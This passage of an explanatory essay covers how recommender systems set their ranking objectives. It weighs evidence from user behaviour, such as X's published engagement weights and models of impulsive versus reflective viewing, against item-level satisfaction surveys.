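# Eliciting What Users Value Before Setting a Recommender System's Objective

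## How a recommender's objective is set and where evidence about users comes from

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for each user. It fills social media feeds, the home pages of video services, playlists in music apps and the front pages of many news sites. Unlike a search engine, it usually works without a query, relying on records of what the user and millions of others have done before. People can read or watch only a small fraction of what is available, so the ranking largely determines what they see.

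A recommender system chooses and orders items to maximise a quantity called its objective, which its builders have to choose. A shop might pick sales. A social network might pick replies, time spent, or the share of posts that people would later call worth their time, and each of these would produce a different feed from the same posts. Finding out which objective users would want, before committing to it, is a separate job from building the software, and people agree much less about how to do it.

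### How a feed is built

Large recommenders have similar designs. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a synthesis by 21 authors from universities, companies and non-profits, describes the common steps. First, moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough filter then cuts the remaining items, possibly billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates that might suit the user. A slower model scores each candidate for this user at this moment. The highest-scoring items go into the feed, often after one more pass that compares them with each other so that a single topic or source does not fill the screen.

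X, formerly Twitter, gave an unusually detailed view of its recommender in August 2026, when it put the ranking code behind its "For You" feed on GitHub, as Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub* (2026). According to X's notes on an earlier release, candidate posts come from accounts the user follows and from a search across the whole site. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, follows one request, for which the system gathers a few thousand posts, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35. The other 15 can replace posts that a later visibility check drops.

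In between, a model makes about sixty predictions about what the viewer will do with each candidate post. These include how likely the viewer is to like the post, reply to it, copy its link or follow its author, how likely they are to mute, block or report, and how many seconds they will look at it. The model does not predict whether the post will do the viewer any good.

A second step turns the predictions into one number, the ranking score. It multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

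score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted chance of one response, or a predicted amount such as seconds of viewing, and each w is that response's weight. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists X's main positive weights as of August: about 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like.

### Where a view of value enters

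In an example with two posts and three possible responses, the third response is an answer rather than an action. It is expressed as the chance that the user, if asked, would say the post was "worth my time".

| | Reply | Like | "Worth my time" | Score with weights 10, 1, 0 | Score with weights 10, 1, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 2.55 |
| Post B | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 3.78 |

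Under the first set of weights, A scores 10 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.05 = 1.05 and B scores 10 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.08 = 0.28, so A ranks higher. (X's August weights also have a ten-to-one ratio of reply to like.) Raising the last weight from 0 to 5 adds 1.5 to A's score and 3.5 to B's, which puts B ahead. The order reverses once the weight passes about 1.9.

The two rankings use the same information about the user. Engineers can check the model's predictions by counting. If it gives a thousand posts a 0.10 chance of a reply, about a hundred should get one. They can't check the weights this way, because even a complete record of replies wouldn't show whether a reply should matter ten times as much as a like. Somebody has to decide that, and a weight of zero is as much a decision as a weight of five. In the first ranking, the system already predicts that the user would probably endorse B but doesn't use that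 prediction.

A company's values can't be read directly from its weights, because the weights reflect scaling as well as judgements of worth. Hutchinson, drawing on Business Insider's reading of the code, puts a copied link at 40 times the value of a like. The ratio is correct, but treating it as a measure of relative value is a little hasty. The weights multiply predicted chances, and people copy links far less often than they like posts. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, this is one reason given in the code for the size of the weights. If a typical post had a 4% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a copied link (invented figures), each would add the same 0.02 to the score. Similarly, the weight of −234 on a report scales up the tiny predicted chance that this particular viewer will report the post. It does not mean that one report cancels 468 likes, as is popularly claimed.

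After adding up a post's weighted predictions, X adjusts the total in ways that also reflect judgement. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and reduces an author's second candidate post to 62.5% of its score and the third to 43.75%. In July 2026 it also began to favour people who follow each other, as Hutchinson reported in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*. The weight on a predicted reply rises from 5 to 20 for an original post by a mutual follower, evidently because someone at X thought that conversation between people who know each other should be more prominent.

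Frequent changes to these settings are normal. By December 2026, the weight on a like was 0.708, and the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72, according to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread that tracks the releases. When Twitter first released its formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that the published file had already changed once.

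Before releasing a change to everyone, the company usually tries it in an A/B test. It gives the new ranking to a small random group of users, keeps a comparable group on the old one, and compares the two groups. Because users were assigned at random, a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the change. If the team is satisfied with the results, it releases the change to more users in stages.

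Suppose a team raises the weight on "worth my time" and finds that survey answers improve while replies fall. According to Stray and colleagues' account of industry practice, people inside the company then negotiate over whether the gain justifies the loss. Teams that win such an argument often set a guardrail, a limit on how far later changes may push their metric back down. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) count choosing which changes to launch as a way of steering a recommender, alongside training the model towards a goal and re-ranking items directly. If a company launches only the changes that raise time spent, its recommender will gradually shift towards that metric, even if the company wrote a good formula.

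### Engagement, preference and value

Most of what X predicts is engagement. In the 2022 synthesis, Stray and colleagues propose defining engagement as behaviour produced in normal use, such as clicks, watch time, likes and replies, that someone takes as a sign of value. Under this definition, the link between the behaviour and the value is a hypothesis, which may fail for a given signal or user. The value may be to the user, the platform or somebody else, so a behaviour can count as engagement because it is good for business.

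A revealed preference is what a person's choices or behaviour suggest they want. A stated preference is what they say they want when asked. A value is what they hold to be important on reflection, rather than what they want in the moment. Someone who watches short clips until two in the morning reveals a preference for more clips, but may say at breakfast that they want fewer. Neither preference is quite a value, because the person might value having patience left for their children and may never have connected that with an app.

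When all three agree, as they often do, the choice of evidence hardly matters. But they sometimes differ. Many people report watching more television than they endorse in retrospect, and *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that users did not prefer the political tweets an engagement-based algorithm selected for them.

*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) argues that most recommenders of any importance still optimise the immediate response of one user at a time. The paper uses a simple model to show the limits of equating a user's affinity for an item with the item's benefit to that user. The model represents each user u and each item c as a list of numbers, and measures affinity by the dot product u · c. If affinity equals benefit and the estimates are perfect, the best policy is to show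 each user the item with the largest u · c. But real estimates are uncertain, and people benefit (or not) from months of use rather than from a single item. Even if affinity did equal benefit, adding it up across users would assume a particular way to trade one person's interests against another's.

### Three sources of data

If engagement might not match what users value, the designer needs evidence to check whether it does. Stray and colleagues sort the available evidence into behaviour, surveys and human annotation.

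Behaviour is the most plentiful source by many orders of magnitude, and it is a by-product of people using the service. It includes buttons that users press to instruct the system, such as a thumbs-down, as well as clicks and purchases that they make for their own reasons. But behaviour is hard to interpret. Dwell time, the time a person spends on an item, varies with whether the item was the first one they clicked in a list. It also varies between readers. If older people read more slowly, a system that treats dwell time as satisfaction will overestimate how satisfied they are. People also act on poor information, from habit or bias, or because they have stopped expecting anything better. Collecting behavioural data also reduces users' privacy, a problem that the other two sources mostly avoid.

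A survey lets a company ask users about what it cares about. Facebook has asked users whether individual posts were worth their time, and YouTube asks people to rate videos it recommended earlier. But surveys try users' patience, and only a tiny fraction of users ever see a question, so companies train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. Wording and context can shift the results a good deal, some respondents give the answer that makes them look good, and different demographic groups may use the same scale differently. Online respondents also answer casually, so researchers need checks to screen out those who were not paying attention.

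In human annotation, people label items, usually for pay. Users also contribute labels when they flag posts, as do professional creators. For example, editors at the Swedish public broadcaster rate each story for importance, public service value and lifespan. Annotation can capture qualities that clicks don't reveal, such as whether an argument is constructive. But every label costs money, coverage is patchy, raters disagree, the choice of raters biases the result, and some of the material is bad for raters' mental health. Another important limit for eliciting users' values is that a label records what the rater thinks of an item, which may have little to do with what the user who sees it cares about.

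### From a value to a metric

Before a recommender can rank by a value such as tolerance or well-being, someone has to turn it into a number, which social scientists call operationalising. Stray and colleagues illustrate this with a news service that wants its readers to understand political views other than their own. The team decides to pursue this by making recommendations more diverse, and writes an instruction for raters, such as "Does this set of articles include constructive contributions from multiple perspectives?" The raters mark examples as good or bad, and a model learns to predict their verdict on any list of articles. That prediction is then used in the ranking.

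The service now uses diversity in place of tolerance, the raters' verdict in place of diversity, and the model's guess in place of the verdict. Each substitute is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the team wants. The first is probably the weakest, since the evidence that diverse news makes people more tolerant is mixed. The other two can be checked with standard tests of validity and reliability. A valid metric covers the whole concept and agrees with accepted measures of it. A reliable one gives similar results when the measurement is repeated, the raters change, or the question is reworded. Stray and colleagues add legitimacy as a test, since two metrics that track an outcome equally well are not interchangeable if the people affected accept only one of them.

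A proxy can also become less accurate once people know that it decides something they care about, because they start optimizing for the proxy itself. This is Goodhart's law, and the usual example is teaching to the test. Within days of X's weights becoming public, Business Insider turned them into guidance on what to post, which Hutchinson passed on to readers who post for a living.

The history of clickbait shows how designers revise a recommender's objective after it causes problems. Stray and colleagues (2021) recount that early recommenders often ranked items by the chance of a click, which rewarded attention-grabbing headlines regardless of the content. Designers responded with measures that were harder to game, such as dwell time or how a post's clicks compared with its shares. Later, Facebook and others trained models on examples that people had labelled as clickbait, which worked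 better than the hand-made formulas. Yet switching from clicks to time spent in the app may reduce clickbait while encouraging compulsive use. Stray and colleagues' broader criticism is that this process is reactive. Designers address problems once they notice them, which gives priority to the problems that affect them and their friends, and to their moral views.

Better metrics do not solve that problem, because someone must first choose the value a metric is meant to measure. In the 2024 journal version of their synthesis, Stray and colleagues start their advice to companies after this choice has been made, and they call the choice itself a major open problem.

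People who have tried to work out what users value disagree about which evidence to trust. Some think that a careful enough analysis of users' behaviour will reveal this. Others would ask individuals, through surveys or by letting them give the feed instructions in plain words. Others think that because the objective affects everyone, people should decide on it together, by voting or after deliberation, rather than one user at a time. And some doubt that a preference elicited by any method can be taken as given, because the feed may have helped to form it.

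## The case for learning values from behaviour

Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that a theory of consumer demand could rest on purchases alone, with no claims about the shopper's mind. If a shopper buys a pear when she could have had an apple for the same money, she reveals that she prefers the pear. The theory requires only that her choices be consistent. She shouldn't take the apple on another day when the pear is just as affordable, and her choices shouldn't form a circle, such as pear over apple, apple over plum and plum over pear. If her choices are consistent, an economist can give each option a number, its utility, such that she always chose the affordable option with the highest number.

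People can choose consistently and still choose badly. Someone who empties a bowl of potato chips every evening, and regrets it every evening, passes the consistency test. To infer that what she chose was better for her, an observer also has to assume that they both know what her options were, that her tastes didn't change while he watched, and that she picked what she judged best rather than what was nearest. These assumptions are less likely to hold for a feed than for a fruit stall, because a shopper can compare a pear with an apple, while someone scrolling is mostly choosing between stopping and an item she hasn't seen yet.

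The case for behaviour is strong, and its critics accept much of it. Behavioural data is plentiful and takes no extra time from users. It covers people who would never answer a survey, as well as items posted only minutes ago. It also predicts well. *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016) cites Xavier Amatriain, who worked on recommendations at Netflix, as saying that behavioural signals beat explicit ratings "almost always".

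Behaviour is also harder to fake than a survey answer. A user can claim to love documentaries in seconds, but watching one takes ninety minutes. However, *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports that some users do consider what the system will show them next when they click. People can also be wrong about themselves, in which case a system that relies on their behaviour will serve them better than one that relies on their answers.

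Defenders of this view can accept that users don't endorse every click and still argue that behaviour contains enough information to correct its own errors. Somebody who watches one more clip at midnight may be acting on impulse, but somebody who has come back every week for six months has had many chances, away from the screen, to decide that the service isn't worth it. Defenders argue that a platform with a decent model of the mistakes people make can use behaviour to work out what users want.

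### When longer sessions mean happier users

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and has to decide whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will move the bowl, so a well-meaning host who always refills it can make things worse. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a platform which reads engagement as preference is in the same position. They deliberately leave out advertising and profit, and the platform still goes wrong even though its only aim is to make its users happy.

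The model divides the user into two decision-makers. System 2 thinks ahead, and the model counts its preferences as the user's real ones. System 1 is impulsive and quicker. If an item appeals to system 1, the user moves straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, system 2 decides. Four quantities govern what happens:

- v is the value of an average item to system 2, for as long as system 2 is still interested.
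- q is the span of the content, the chance after each item that system 2 wants another.
- p is its moreishness, the chance that an item appeals to system 1.
- W is what the user would have gained by spending the same time on something else.

A session then has two phases. System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of these brings a net gain of v − W. After that it has had enough, but the user can't leave until system 1 loses interest too, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. These bring no value and still cost W each. Adding the two phases gives:

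session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app, and it foresees both phases. If the second line is negative, the user doesn't open the app and the session length is zero.

Items in the first phase are "wanted" here, and those in the second are "unwanted". Session length is the number of wanted items plus the number of unwanted ones. Each wanted item adds v − W to utility, and each unwanted one subtracts W. If p is zero, there are no unwanted items, so utility is (v − W) times session length, and longer sessions mean happier users as long as the value of an item stays the same. If p is above zero, a change to the feed may add items of both kinds. The user gains only if the number of added wanted items times (v − W) exceeds the number of added unwanted items times W, but the platform sees only the total number of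 items.

Suppose a video app can fill its feed with woodworking lessons or prank clips. An average item of either kind is worth 2 to system 2, and the time the user spends on it would be worth 1 elsewhere (all figures are invented).

| | Span q | Moreishness p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodworking lessons | 0.80 | 0.20 | 5 | 0.25 | 5.25 | 4.75 |
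| Prank clips | 0.75 | 0.75 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1 |

The pranks would win an A/B test on session length by a wide margin, although the user benefits nearly five times as much from the lessons.

If the app then selects even more moreish pranks, sessions lengthen until, at p = 0.80, they reach 8 items and utility falls to exactly zero. At p = 0.81 utility is negative and the user quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". The team sees engagement climb steadily and then collapse, with no warning in the session data. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero utility.

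The two rankings can also differ without impulse, when content holds people for longer because it takes longer to give them what they came for. With p at zero, a repair guide that needs ten videos, each with a net value of 0.3, yields a utility of 3. One that does the job in two videos, each with a net value of 2, yields 4 in a fifth of the time. Kleinberg and colleagues show that, in their model, if the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available content, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value.

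Moreishness isn't always bad either. Many things are gripping because they are good. Suppose that value rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + p, with a span of 0.75 and W = 1 as before. Utility rises from 4 at p = 0 to a peak of 5 at p = 0.5, then falls to zero at about p = 0.88. Over that whole range, the average session grows from 4 items to about 11.5. Engagement is therefore a good guide to utility up to p = 0.5, but a very poor one after that because it keeps rising while utility falls.

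Maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility if no content on a service is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a bound on the utility lost in that case, which supports learning values from behaviour on services that meet these conditions. A library of piano lessons might meet them, though an endless feed of short videos seems less likely to.

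### Why more data does not settle it

In the basic model, a platform can't solve the problem by looking at the whole distribution of session lengths instead of the average. The two phases have the same mathematical form, so swapping the values of span and moreishness leaves the distribution unchanged. The platform could therefore learn both numbers from its logs, but not which is which. Suppose that an item is worth 5 and time is still worth 1. A span of 0.8 and a moreishness of 0.2 give the user a utility of 19.75. Swapping the two numbers lowers utility to 1, but the logs look the same.

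Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved something much more general in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They describe a person by two things. One is a reward function, which represents what she wants. The other is a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all her biases and bad habits. An observer sees only the actions, and for any actions whatsoever, at least three explanations fit perfectly:

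- She is fully rational, and her reward function favours exactly what she did.
- She is fully anti-rational. She always does the worst thing by her own lights, and her reward function is the first one with its sign reversed.
- She wants nothing in particular, and her planner is a fixed routine that would produce these actions whatever she wanted.

Watching her for another year won't help, because each explanation can absorb whatever she does next.

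The title rejects the natural reply, which is to prefer the simplest explanation. Each of the three explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour plus a short instruction, such as "maximise" or "minimise", so each is about as simple as an explanation of that behaviour can be. The account most people would believe, in which she has fairly sensible wants and some specific human weaknesses, is probably more complicated, so a preference for simplicity gives no reason to choose it.

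We need knowledge about people that isn't in the logs to reject the idea that those who scroll until two in the morning loathe the clips and always do the opposite of what they want. This doesn't make behaviour useless, but anyone who infers preferences from it has to add an assumption about how the two are connected, and no amount of behaviour can confirm that assumption. Kleinberg and colleagues, for example, stipulate that system 2's preferences are the user's own. Each of the methods below adds another assumption, and some are much more plausible than others.

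### Anchoring on one trusted signal

One approach is to find a single response whose meaning is fairly clear and use it to interpret all the others. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, did this with data on the notifications that Twitter's software chose to send to users. They used the "See less often" button as their anchor signal, assuming that anyone who presses it on a notification did not value that notification. Few people press the button, so it provides no direct evidence about most notifications, but it can still help show how strongly a click or a reply indicates that a user valued one.

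A stripped-down version of the inference, with invented figures, goes like this:

1. Twitter sends some notifications at random, and users click on 10% of them. The method treats these random notifications as worthless, so it takes 10% as the click rate for anything that users don't value.
2. It assumes that users value half of all notifications. The other half get clicks at the 10% rate, so 5% of all notifications attract a click from someone who doesn't value them.
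3. On 0.1% of all notifications, the user clicks and then presses "See less often". By the anchor assumption, none of these had value. So people who click on something they don't value press the button 0.1/5 = 2% of the time.
4. Among notifications that users clicked and then replied to, only 0.2% get a press. That is a tenth of the 2% rate, so about a tenth of them were unwanted. A reply after a click therefore implies a 90% chance that the user valued the notification.

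The full method does the same for about a dozen behaviours at once, using a Bayesian network (a diagram of which variables directly influence which others). It needs three conditions. The anchor must depend on value, whatever else the user did. It must come last, so that pressing the button doesn't cause further behaviour. And among people who pressed it, how they reached the button must be unrelated to whether they valued the item.

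Milli and colleagues fitted the network to three days of data on every user interaction with these notifications. The estimated chance of value rose from a neutral 50% to 65% if the user clicked, 77% if they watched a video, 93% if they replied, and 95% if they lingered on the tweet for more than 12 seconds. The model also let the meaning of a behaviour depend on context, which a fixed weight per behaviour can't do. A long spell in the app was strong evidence of value (91%) if the user had opened the notification from their phone's home screen, but much weaker evidence (64%) if they had clicked from the notifications tab, since they were already in the app.

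The results depended heavily on the diagram. In an earlier version with no direct link from clicks to the button, a click *lowered* the chance of value to 32%, and most other behaviours also lowered it. The researchers eventually worked out that people often click on something to see what it is before deciding that they don't want it. They could not have determined from the data which diagram was correct. They reasonably chose the one whose results made sense, but this built their own view of what behaviour should mean into the measurement.

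The anchor also determines what "value" means. If it is "See less often", then value is roughly the absence of annoyance, and a prank clip that someone watches at midnight without irritation will score well. Positive anchors have problems too. Milli and colleagues rejected Twitter's "favorite" because people also used it to bookmark tweets or to end a conversation politely. And treating every random notification as worthless is a strong assumption, as they more or less admit by calling this step a heuristic. They checked whether the estimates were coherent, but did not compare them with what users said they valued.

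### Watching who comes back

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, system 1 can prolong a session, but system 2 decides whether to start one, so whether people open the app is a different source of evidence from how long they stay. If a change makes sessions longer while fewer people open the app, the platform should suspect that it has made the content more moreish. If session length and active users both increase, the change probably helped. The researchers also suggest testing with breaks, because a pause in the feed lets system 2 decide whether to continue. If many users leave as soon as they reach a break, they had probably stayed longer than they wanted to. These tests all use behavioural data, but interpreting it requires a theory of how breaks affect people.

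Return visits can also become the main signal. In *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), a user's visits become more frequent when the items they consume are good enough to outweigh a natural tendency to drift away, and less frequent when they are not. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, go further and try to separate two reasons for returning. Each session leaves behind two pulls towards the next one. The pull from system 1 reflects how moreish the session was and fades quickly. The pull from system 2 reflects how useful it was and fades slowly. The rate at which a user returns at time t is:

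rate(t) = μ + Σ [ a₁b₁e^(−b₁s) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂s) ]

Here μ is the user's background rate of visiting, the sum runs over all past sessions, and s is the time since each session. The a's are the total strength of each pull, and the b's set how fast it fades, with b₁ larger than b₂. Statisticians call this a Hawkes process and also use it to model earthquakes, where each shock makes further shocks more likely for a while.

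Agarwal and colleagues mostly use b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 1 in their simulations. If the two pulls have equal total strength, the impulsive one is four times as strong as the useful one immediately after a session. One unit of time later, the impulsive pull has almost vanished and is only a fifth as strong as the useful one. Visits soon after a session therefore mainly reflect impulse, and later visits mainly reflect usefulness. The method compares sessions with different content to estimate one set of tastes for each system, and the recommender can then rank items by the system 2 tastes alone. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, if the model is right, the method will recover both sets given enough data.

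The method relies on the assumption that impulse fades faster than satisfaction. When the two decayed at the same rate in simulations, the estimates of the user's tastes were badly wrong. This is a problem because the model leaves out long-term addiction, and a service that people check compulsively for years is the kind a platform would most want to detect. People also return to some services because their friends or customers are there, even if they don't much like the services themselves.

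There is also a practical problem. Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data generated from their own model. One test used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each for a single simulated user. A real person who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that much data. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling users who behave alike, which would help but assumes that those users also want the same things.

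Return visits are probably better evidence of what users value than minutes watched, but a company shouldn't simply make them its new target. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform could raise its daily user count by making every session so enticing that its short-lived pull keeps bringing people back.

### Subtracting habit and circumstance

The most developed version of this approach already runs on YouTube Shorts, a short-video feed that is one of the largest feeds in the world. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which starts from the premise that most raw signals mean different things in different circumstances. Thirty seconds of viewing could mean that someone finished a short video or left a longer one early. Some people press the like button on everything they see, while others never press it.

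The model predicts a user's response to a video in two parts. A baseline uses the video's length, the circumstances of the session and the user's general habits, but has no information about how well the video suits the user. A second part is trained to explain only what the baseline leaves unexplained. If a user who almost never presses "like" presses it on a three-minute video, the baseline explains very little of that response, and the rest counts as evidence of preference.

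Three hidden factors summarise this remainder: consumption, the tendency to respond actively, and valence, meaning whether the response is favourable or hostile. During training, watching informs the first factor, while likes, dislikes and survey answers inform the other two. When ranking videos, YouTube uses consumption and valence but drops the tendency to respond, because an urge to react isn't evidence of liking.

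In a 14-day A/B test, the new model raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67% compared with the existing system, without significantly changing the guardrail metrics. It also predicted likes better, scoring 0.32 on a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for the old system. The baseline alone scored 0.19 and the hidden factors alone 0.07, so a like is evidently hard to interpret without knowing who gave it.

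This live result is the best evidence that modelling the user works in practice, since the other methods in this section have nothing comparable. But it does not show that behaviour alone is enough. Chang and colleagues point out that, without further constraints, the hidden factors could come out rotated or with their signs reversed, so that the valence factor might measure dislike. To solve this small-scale version of the Armstrong–Mindermann problem, Chang and colleagues fix the sign with responses that have a known polarity, including explicit negative feedback and answers to satisfaction surveys, so users' own statements help to set the direction. In three separate training runs, the videos that people liked and those that drew negative feedback ended up 1.7 to 2 standard deviations apart on the valence factor, always in the same direction.

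The method also assumes that whatever length and habit can predict is noise, which is probably mostly true. But the consumption factor still raises a video's rank, and it is based on viewing, which people often do without giving any feedback. If someone watches forty prank clips without pressing anything and later wishes they hadn't, the model has little information to distinguish them from someone who enjoyed all forty. The paper does not say how YouTube measures enjoyment, so it is hard to know whether the 2.67% would hold up if viewers were asked the next morning whether they had enjoyed what they watched.

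### What the feed never shows

All of these methods interpret responses to items the platform has already chosen to show, and users cannot reveal a preference for something they have never seen. Suppose a popular kind of video is worth 1 to everybody, while a niche kind is worth 10 to one user in twenty and nothing to the rest. A platform that always shows the popular kind gives users an average utility of 1 per visit. If it showed everyone the niche kind once and then served each group the kind it liked more, the average would rise to 1.45 from the second visit on.

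A platform that measures success by clicks has no reason to try this. It counts a click from a delighted user the same as one from a mildly contented user, so it gains nothing by finding the enthusiasts, and it loses the other nineteen users' clicks on the trial visit. The enthusiasts will keep clicking on the popular videos, and their behaviour will suggest that they are satisfied.

Showing both kinds of video side by side avoids this problem. If nineteen users pick the popular video and the twentieth picks the niche one, the platform loses hardly any clicks and learns who the enthusiasts are. This is also much closer to Samuelson's fruit stall, because the user is choosing between two things they can see. It does add the assumption that people pick what is better for them when both options are on the screen, which seems fair for woodworking against football but is less convincing when one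 of the options is a prank clip. Kleinberg and colleagues extend their model to menus and show that each extra thumbnail is another chance to tempt system 1. If each has a 20% chance of doing so, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five succeeds. In their examples, the number of options that maximises engagement therefore tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user, though they also construct a case where it is lower.

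### The cost of being understood

Learning values from behaviour is supposed to require nothing extra of users, but this holds only if they are willing to accept whatever the system infers. A user who wants the system to learn something other than what her impulses suggest has to deliberately behave differently, which means turning down things she would have enjoyed.

Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how much a user must do to teach a recommender what she prefers. In one example, a person plays music while working. Calm music suits her better, but she also likes a certain singer, whose songs distract her and keep her listening for longer. Her deliberate system 2 decides whether to accept what the app offers, and her impulsive system 1 decides how long she then listens. The app is designed to maximise listening time, so by default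 it plays the singer. She can change this by refusing the singer's songs, but each time she gives up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later.

In the hard case, where the app's other listeners have made the singer a firm default, refusing is worth it only if she plans far enough ahead:

horizon > r(calm) / [ r(calm) − r(singer) ]

Each r is the reward she gets from one kind of music, and the horizon is roughly the number of future recommendations she takes into account. If calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer 8, she must look more than 5 recommendations ahead. If the singer is worth 9, she must look more than 10 ahead. If she is less patient than this, her best course is to accept the singer every time, which counts as success under the app's objective. So the users who find it hard to look past the next song most need to correct the system but are the least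 likely to do it.

A "not now" button helps. Suppose that pressing it carries a penalty of 1 for her, and that she listens to the singer for twice as long as to calm music. With rewards of 10 and 8, the required horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.5. The button works because it lets her tell the app something without giving up the music. There should be *some* penalty, so that the app can take a press as a sign that she means it. Shirali's result depends on the app knowing how each type of user behaves and responding in the best way for its own engagement, so the exact numbers shouldn't be taken too seriously. But the direction of the effect seems right, which suggests that a platform that wants to learn from behaviour should give users more ways to object.

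### People who want to change

In their critique, Ekstrand and Willemsen give two explanations for a user who says one thing and does another. Either she doesn't understand her own desires, in which case the system should follow her behaviour, or she is unhappy with her behaviour and would like to change it. In the second case, a system that learns from her past will reinforce the behaviour she is trying to stop. They recall a 2014 talk in which Neil Hunt of Netflix said that the company could not tell from its key metric, whether people watch, if someone was getting value from the service or was addicted to it.

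Most of their examples are about doing something new rather than overcoming addiction. Someone may want to eat better, use less energy, develop a taste for a new kind of music, or stop reading posts that make her angry. A conference organiser may want speakers with perspectives that earlier conferences lacked. Past choices are a poor guide to these goals even if every choice was rational, so a better model of impulse would not help. They describe an energy-saving recommender that ranks measures by difficulty, from switching off the lights to buying an efficient washing machine, and suggests those within a person's reach. It can use behaviour to estimate how far along she is, but only after it has been established that she wants to save energy.

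Ekstrand and Willemsen also argue that people may resent a system that ignores what they say, even when it predicts them well. When Twitter switched from a chronological feed to a ranked one, for example, vocal users complained that the company didn't understand how they used the service. If a technology only observes people, the two argue, people can only accept or reject what it offers. They don't want to abandon behavioural data or A/B tests, and they accept that such data usually produces better recommendations in shopping and entertainment. They propose that designers also ask users what they want the recommender to help them do, and whether they are satisfied with the choices they have been making.

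## The case for asking users about what they have just seen

Many platforms already survey users about their satisfaction, usually by asking one question about one video or post, which researchers call an item-level survey. At a workshop for academics and platform staff, five of the seven platforms present said they were using such surveys (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*).

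The main argument for asking users is that their answers give the platform information that their behaviour can't. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that different explanations can fit the same behaviour equally well. If a user says she was dissatisfied with a prank clip, the platform has a reason to prefer one explanation of why she watched it over another. It still has to assume that she answered honestly and knew her own mind, but this seems easier to accept than the assumption that users enjoy every minute they watch.

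Survey answers are rare but fairly trustworthy, like the "See less often" button that Milli and colleagues used as an anchor signal. With a survey, though, the platform chooses whom to ask. Only users who are annoyed enough press the button, and a small minority of users produce most likes and comments. A platform can ask about a random sample of views, including views by people who never press anything. It can also ask what a user was responding to. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a user likes a photo of a celebrity at the Grammys, but she may like the awards, the artist or the dress.

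### From a few answers to a prediction for every item

YouTube added watch time to its ranking in 2012 to counter clickbait, and views immediately fell by 20%. Watch time was flawed too, and YouTube's 2021 account of its recommender gives the example of staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. The company therefore asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime".

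Facebook began asking users "Is this post worth your time?" in 2019. In May, Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin (2019) announced in *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* that the answers would help rank links, and Facebook extended this to photos and videos in August. Gupta (2021), in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, described tests of further questions, such as whether a post was inspiring and whether people wanted to see more or less about cooking, sport or politics. Meta, Facebook's parent company, also lists the "worth your time" survey in its public explanation of ranking.

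Platforms differ in the details, but the basic procedure is similar:

1. Pick a small random sample of views and show one question with each.
2. Give more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom answer.
3. Train a model to predict the answer from what the platform already knows about the user and the item.
4. Run the model on every candidate item and feed its output into the ranking score.

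*USM* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a TikTok model that predicts the probability of each survey answer, such as "I don't like it". For the last step, TikTok multiplies each probability by its own weight and adds the results to the ranking score, like the "worth my time" column in the example with posts A and B.

The procedure has to rely on prediction because answers are scarce. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views, and that users answer fewer than 2% of those questionnaires. A billion views therefore produce about 5 million questionnaires and at most about 100,000 answers, or one for every 10,000 views. Most videos will never receive an answer, and neither will most pairings of a user with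 a type of video.

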